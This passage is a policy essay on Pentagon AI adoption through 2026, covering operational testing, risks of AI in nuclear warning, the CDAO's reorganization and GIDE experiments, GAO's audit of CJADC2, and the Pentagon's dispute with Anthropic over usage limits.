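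Fast purchasing routes add to the difficulty. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees who oppose the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. AI systems that the Pentagon wants quickly are likely candidates for such routes. The Pentagon tries out some software with its users in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), but these can't replace an independent tester because the CDAO both runs them and fields the software.

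The letter also objects that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Without them, it is harder for outsiders to learn which weapons failed their tests. Congress has pushed back by requiring the Pentagon, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### Nuclear uses far from the launch decision

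Sheppard took the question of trust to nuclear weapons in December 2020, in CSIS's *Left of Launch*. On a timeline that runs from left to right, everything "left of launch" happens before anyone fires. She opposed using AI to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, but thought that debate had drawn attention away from less visible uses, which senior decision-makers might not even recognize as nuclear. She named four areas that needed assessment:

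- security and defense
- intelligence and warning
- modeling, simulation and data analysis
- logistics and maintenance

Machine learning could shape the design of the next ballistic missile or become part of the supply system that supports nuclear forces. Sheppard also pointed out that conventional forces were adopting AI quickly, and that people might underestimate the consequences for nuclear command and control. She recommended managing the risk where excluding AI was unreasonable or impossible.

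One of her examples was a vision model that detects an adversary's mobile missile launchers and helps direct surveillance satellites, while a human still makes any decision about nuclear use. The following hypothetical chain of events shows how an error in such a model could reach that human.

Suppose the model has learned to recognize launchers mostly from pictures of exercises. During a crisis, it labels nine covered logging trucks as launchers leaving their base. The detections prompt satellites to take more pictures of the same roads, and the model repeats its mistake, which looks like confirmation. An analyst with hundreds of images to review checks a few and reports that the adversary appears to be dispersing its missiles. The report reaches the president's advisers as one sentence in a briefing, with no image and no mention of the model. Dispersal can be a preparation for war, so the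 president puts US forces on higher alert. The adversary notices and responds by actually dispersing its launchers.

The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If the model misses launchers, leaders may wrongly believe they could destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike.

Nobody in this story gives AI authority over nuclear weapons. An analyst with more time, a source independent of the model, or a briefing that included the claim's origin could have stopped the error.

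### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Sheppard's view on launch authority has become widely accepted. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) described a growing international consensus after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains why such promises are not enough. If an automated system processes all the satellite and radar data and gives a national leader a confident recommendation, a human is in the loop but has no information except what the system provides. Lin cites a false alarm from November 1979, when somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI combining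 all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and that recognizing the mistake required looking beyond the data.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, is less worried. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Long notes that US missile warning is already highly automated and considers the added risk of an AI false alarm modest by comparison. AI could also add other evidence, such as intelligence on whether the adversary's forces are getting ready. That might have exposed the 1979 tape, since a real attack would probably have come with other signs. But the added evidence helps only if it is independent. If that intelligence comes from a model that mistakes trucks for launchers, combining the sources could make a false alarm more convincing.

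Long also confirms that part of what Sheppard described as possible now exists. Machine learning tools help with much of the initial processing of satellite images at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and much US nuclear and conventional targeting is based on those images. Long reports no risky results so far and suggests that such tools may prevent errors like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. This record is reassuring about routine work, but it is weak evidence of how the tools would perform in nuclear crises, which are rare. By the same calculation as for the artillery rounds, even 20 crises without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14 percent.

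Like Sheppard, most of these writers judge each use of AI separately. In a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) also consider both risks and opportunities. Lin offers the most practical criteria. A use is less risky if mistakes do little harm, if companies are pursuing something similar, if people have time to review the output, and if they can check it against a known correct answer. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if the damage from a failure can be limited.

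The launcher model does well on some of these criteria in peacetime, when analysts can take a week over an image and wait for another satellite pass. In a crisis they may have minutes, and no way to find out what is under the tarpaulin. The roundtable's organizers list image sorting among the lower-risk uses that the government should try first, which is reasonable for most images but understates the risk for images of nuclear launchers. As a safeguard, they propose that an agency should not move a tool from a supporting role toward more sensitive decisions without new tests and fresh authorization. That would be hard to enforce for the launcher model, because a crisis can change what leaders do with the result while the software and the analysts' routine stay the same.

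## Sheppard's work inside the Pentagon and the state of its AI adoption in 2026

Sheppard wrote about AI in nuclear forces as an outside analyst, but within about a year she was working for the Pentagon, which she had been advising. Kathleen Hicks, who directed Sheppard's program at CSIS until January 2021, became deputy secretary of defense. *The Career Ties of Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks*, by Ramos-Flynn and Jones, identifies eleven of the former colleagues who followed Hicks into the Pentagon. It dates Sheppard's time at CSIS from March 2018 to "August", almost certainly August 2021, after which she became a special assistant to Hicks. Andrew Hunter, Sheppard's co-author on the 2018 report, became the Air Force's acquisition chief and for a time also performed the duties of the Pentagon's top acquisition official.

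Sheppard's official biography lists six parts of the department in her portfolio, including the research and engineering office, the chief information officer and the operational test office. It also lists initiatives she worked on, including the creation of the CDAO and "advancing the digital workforce". She had previously given advice on these subjects. But a special assistant works through someone else's authority, and the biography does not separate her decisions from Hicks's, so it is weak evidence of what she herself changed.

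She then moved to the CDAO's Advanced Command and Control Accelerator, which supplies software, data services and experiments to military headquarters. An undated Potomac Officers Club biography lists her as its deputy director. She was director by March 31, 2025, and the CDAO's website still listed her as director in January 2026. By September, the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed neither Sheppard nor the post. She may have left, or the office may have abolished the job in a reorganization.

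### How the CDAO replaced the JAIC

The JAIC could not make the armed services accept its help with AI, so the Pentagon merged it with three other organizations. According to CDAO's *Organization*, these were the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and Advana, a data analytics program formerly under the comptroller. The new office reached full operational capability in 2022.

The merger put data and AI under one chief, who reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes 2022 memos directing the office to expand proven AI tools across the department and provide digital help in a crisis. But the services kept their own budgets. If the Army and the Navy refused to share a data format, the CDAO's main recourse was still to appeal to the deputy secretary.

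It lost that direct line on August 14, 2025, when Steve Feinberg, by then the deputy secretary, placed the CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. Feinberg argued in a memo that one organization should handle AI from research to use in the field, and that the department's main AI platforms needed a clear long-term owner. A defense official told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the change would add no "review layers or bureaucratic processes".

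The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", and former officials told Breaking Defense (2025) that others might see it that way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) warned that the move could endanger the administration's plans for AI. Feinberg's arrangement makes sense if the main difficulty is getting good prototypes out of the laboratory. But if the main obstacles are the ones Sheppard described in 2020, the critics have the better argument, because a research office has little control over hiring rules or another service's data.

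The CDAO was already losing people. In spring 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported that the departures included Jock Padgett, who had led the work on advanced command and control, and Matt Strohmeyer, who had run GIDE. One official described the organization as "clearly in crisis". Douglas Matty, who became chief in April 2025, was leaving by December to work on missile defense, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, took over in January 2026 as the fourth permanent chief in about four years. The 2018 report had ranked skilled people and managers who understand the technology as the top needs of military AI, and the CDAO was having trouble keeping both.

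### Experiments every 90 days

Sheppard's office worked on Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and allies. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes what soldiers call the "swivel chair", in which an analyst in an operations center reads one system's screen, turns to another, and types the information from both into a third. CJADC2 is supposed to connect the systems so that nobody has to do this. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 with the slogan "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider this goal unrealistic.

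The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) are the CDAO's main way of making such connections. The office took over the series from US Northern Command and relaunched it in January 2023. About every 90 days, teams from the services, the combatant commands and allied forces test software on a military problem, and the users keep the software that works.

Sheppard described the experiments on March 31, 2025, at a Hudson Institute panel on autonomous military systems. She was the official in charge, so she was partly defending her own program. Albon (2025) reports in *New Defense Department experimentation series targets data integration* that Sheppard said GIDE had been "a big surprise" to a department used to spending years on each new system. Operators now received a batch of improvements after every event. They also helped test the updates on the live networks they used every day,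 which Sheppard considered essential to keeping the software in use afterward.

She also announced GIDE X, a series of smaller trials meant to solve specific integration problems before the next main event, such as connecting one sensor's data feed or pulling readiness data from a platform. For example, planners might want to know which ships could sail within two days, but their planning software cannot read the maintenance database that holds the answer. A GIDE X team could build that connection in advance, so that planners could spend the main event finding out whether the information helps them plan.

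Both ideas address complaints in her earlier work. With regular updates, software is no longer assumed to be finished on delivery, and GIDE X reduces technical debt a little at a time, on problems that people have. Perez, who covered the same panel, quotes Sheppard describing the aim as "putting capability in the hands of the users."

### What the auditors found a week later

GAO's audit of CJADC2, published on April 8, 2025, supports much of what Sheppard said about the experiments. US Central Command reported that tools demonstrated in a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours as before. This is the command's own figure and measures only volume, so mistakes could have increased too. The CDAO also joined two large data systems so that planners could see immediately whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Planners had previously collected the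 operational and logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides.

GAO criticized the CJADC2 effort as a whole. After more than five years, the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on it or measure progress. Several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and most were building their own systems. Teams gathered lessons from GIDE and similar experiments but did not share them widely, so one command could spend months on a problem that another had solved.

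Experiments could not remove some obstacles. Officials told GAO that a database critical to cooperation among the United States, Britain and Australia had a security marking that barred all foreigners from seeing it. Missing agreements between allies can also be an obstacle. If the United States has data-sharing agreements with Australia and Japan, but those two have none with each other, it cannot put them on the same network. The 2018 report had recommended starting with allies that already had agreements to exchange data, but agreements with the United States alone may not be enough.

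CJADC2's leaders told GAO that solving these problems was beyond their purview. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, which called for a framework, saying its process for managing groups of related programs would serve that purpose as it matured.

Sheppard and GAO can both be right. A command that takes part in GIDE may get better software every three months while the department cannot tell how close it is to its overall goal. As of August 2026, outsiders could not tell either. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cites sources who said the department had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". When asked whether every combatant command had the latest tools, an official did not answer directly.

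### The 2026 strategy and the evidence of adoption

The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 put speed first and gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects". Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes four of them. GenAI.mil brings commercial chatbots to the department's staff, Swarm Forge works on teams of people and machines, Agent Network puts AI agents into command software, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation and testing.

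The strategy also set a goal of making new frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, available within 30 days of their public release. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute. Such a board could have dealt quickly with the rule that kept analysts from installing Python. But an official in a hurry could also mistake a required test for needless paperwork and waive it. The 30-day deadline adds pressure because testers who have just learned how one model fails must soon start again with its successor.

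GenAI.mil has spread very quickly. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and during 2026 the CDAO counted one million users and nearly 40 million prompts. That is fewer than 40 prompts per user, which many people could write in a day or two of serious work. The figures show that access is no longer the problem for unclassified work and that a large part of the workforce was curious, but not how many people came to depend on the tools or what the department gained.

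The Pentagon shows other signs of change. Its procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The CDAO says Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days.

Funding has also grown, although headline totals can overstate how much is for AI. The budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but MeriTalk reports that only $200 million of it was specifically for AI and automation. Much of the rest was for drones, ships and other vehicles. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software that grew out of Project Maven. In March 2026, Feinberg ordered officials to make it a formal program by the end of September to give it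 stable funding. That would avoid the wait for money that Sheppard described in 2020.

### Is AI still specific to each problem?

The 2018 report advised the government to diversify its AI investments because progress on one problem rarely carried over to the next. GenAI.mil is good evidence that this is no longer true of much office work. The same model can summarize a mechanic's notes, draft a contract and write a program that matches part numbers in two databases. In 2018, summarizing the notes would have needed its own project and labeled examples, and writing the program would have needed a programmer. General-purpose models also reduce the data problem, because they can read the free-text notes that Sheppard counted among the Pentagon's "dirty" data.

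A model that writes fluently about naval logistics lacks current data on which ships are ready to sail. Someone has to get permission for the model to access that data and then connect it. Someone also has to test the model on each new task, because summarizing maintenance notes well is little evidence that it can identify targets.

The CDAO's GenAI.mil reached a million people within months, mostly because they could use it without connecting it to anything. Agent Network, which the CDAO launched with US Indo-Pacific Command, begins with building a framework for agents, and deployment of its first targeting agents is planned within a year. It is taking longer partly out of proper caution, because targeting mistakes can do more harm than mistakes in a memo. But connecting agents to a command's data and procedures also takes work that a desktop chatbot does not need.

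The premise has proved wrong about the algorithm but right about much of what surrounds it. This strengthens the report's central claim, because a capable model is now the easiest part to obtain. But fewer offices now need a model built for them, which weakens one argument for dealing with many small data science firms.

Relying on a few large suppliers has its own risks, as the Pentagon found in early 2026 in its dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When neither gave way, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that commanders can't plan around a supplier's veto.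 Anthropic answers that models are not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law was not written for software that can assemble scattered records about millions of people.

In her 2020 brief, Sheppard had noted unease among technology workers about their companies' defense work, but in this dispute the company's management was setting the conditions. Whoever is right, a department that can switch between several models is less exposed to such disputes, which is a newer reason to use more than one. Command software may be harder to switch. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared becoming locked into one contractor's AI suite, which the CDAO was using in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor.

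### Foundations first, or fielding first?

The CDAO's earlier strategy for data, analytics and AI included an "AI Hierarchy of Needs", which prioritized what an organization must have before it can use AI widely and keep it working. The case for this order is that early shortcuts are hard to undo. A combatant command that builds its own data system gets something useful sooner, but each such system adds more formats and contracts to reconcile. GAO warned that progress on CJADC2 would probably depend on joining separate efforts later. A popular tool can make this harder, since users will resist giving it up for a common one.

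The case for fielding first is that planners are bad at predicting which foundations people will need. From 2020 to 2024, for example, the CJADC2 coordinating team produced a strategy, an implementation plan, a reference architecture and several other documents, but Air Force officials and some combatant commands told GAO that these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Meanwhile, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps made 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment. It learned what was missing by using the software, so its officers did not have to guess which database to clean up first.

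The record since 2022 supports fielding first when one organization controls the data, the software and the users. The corps did, and so did Project Maven when it started with the Pentagon's own drone video. GIDE X extends the method to problems that a few organizations can agree to fix together. The method works less well when a team needs something from an organization that has no reason to help. A team can discover in a 90-day trial that it needs another agency's database, but it cannot change the database's security marking before the next trial. GAO concluded that classification problems need the attention of the department's senior leaders, but since August 2025 the CDAO has had to go through another office to reach the deputy secretary.
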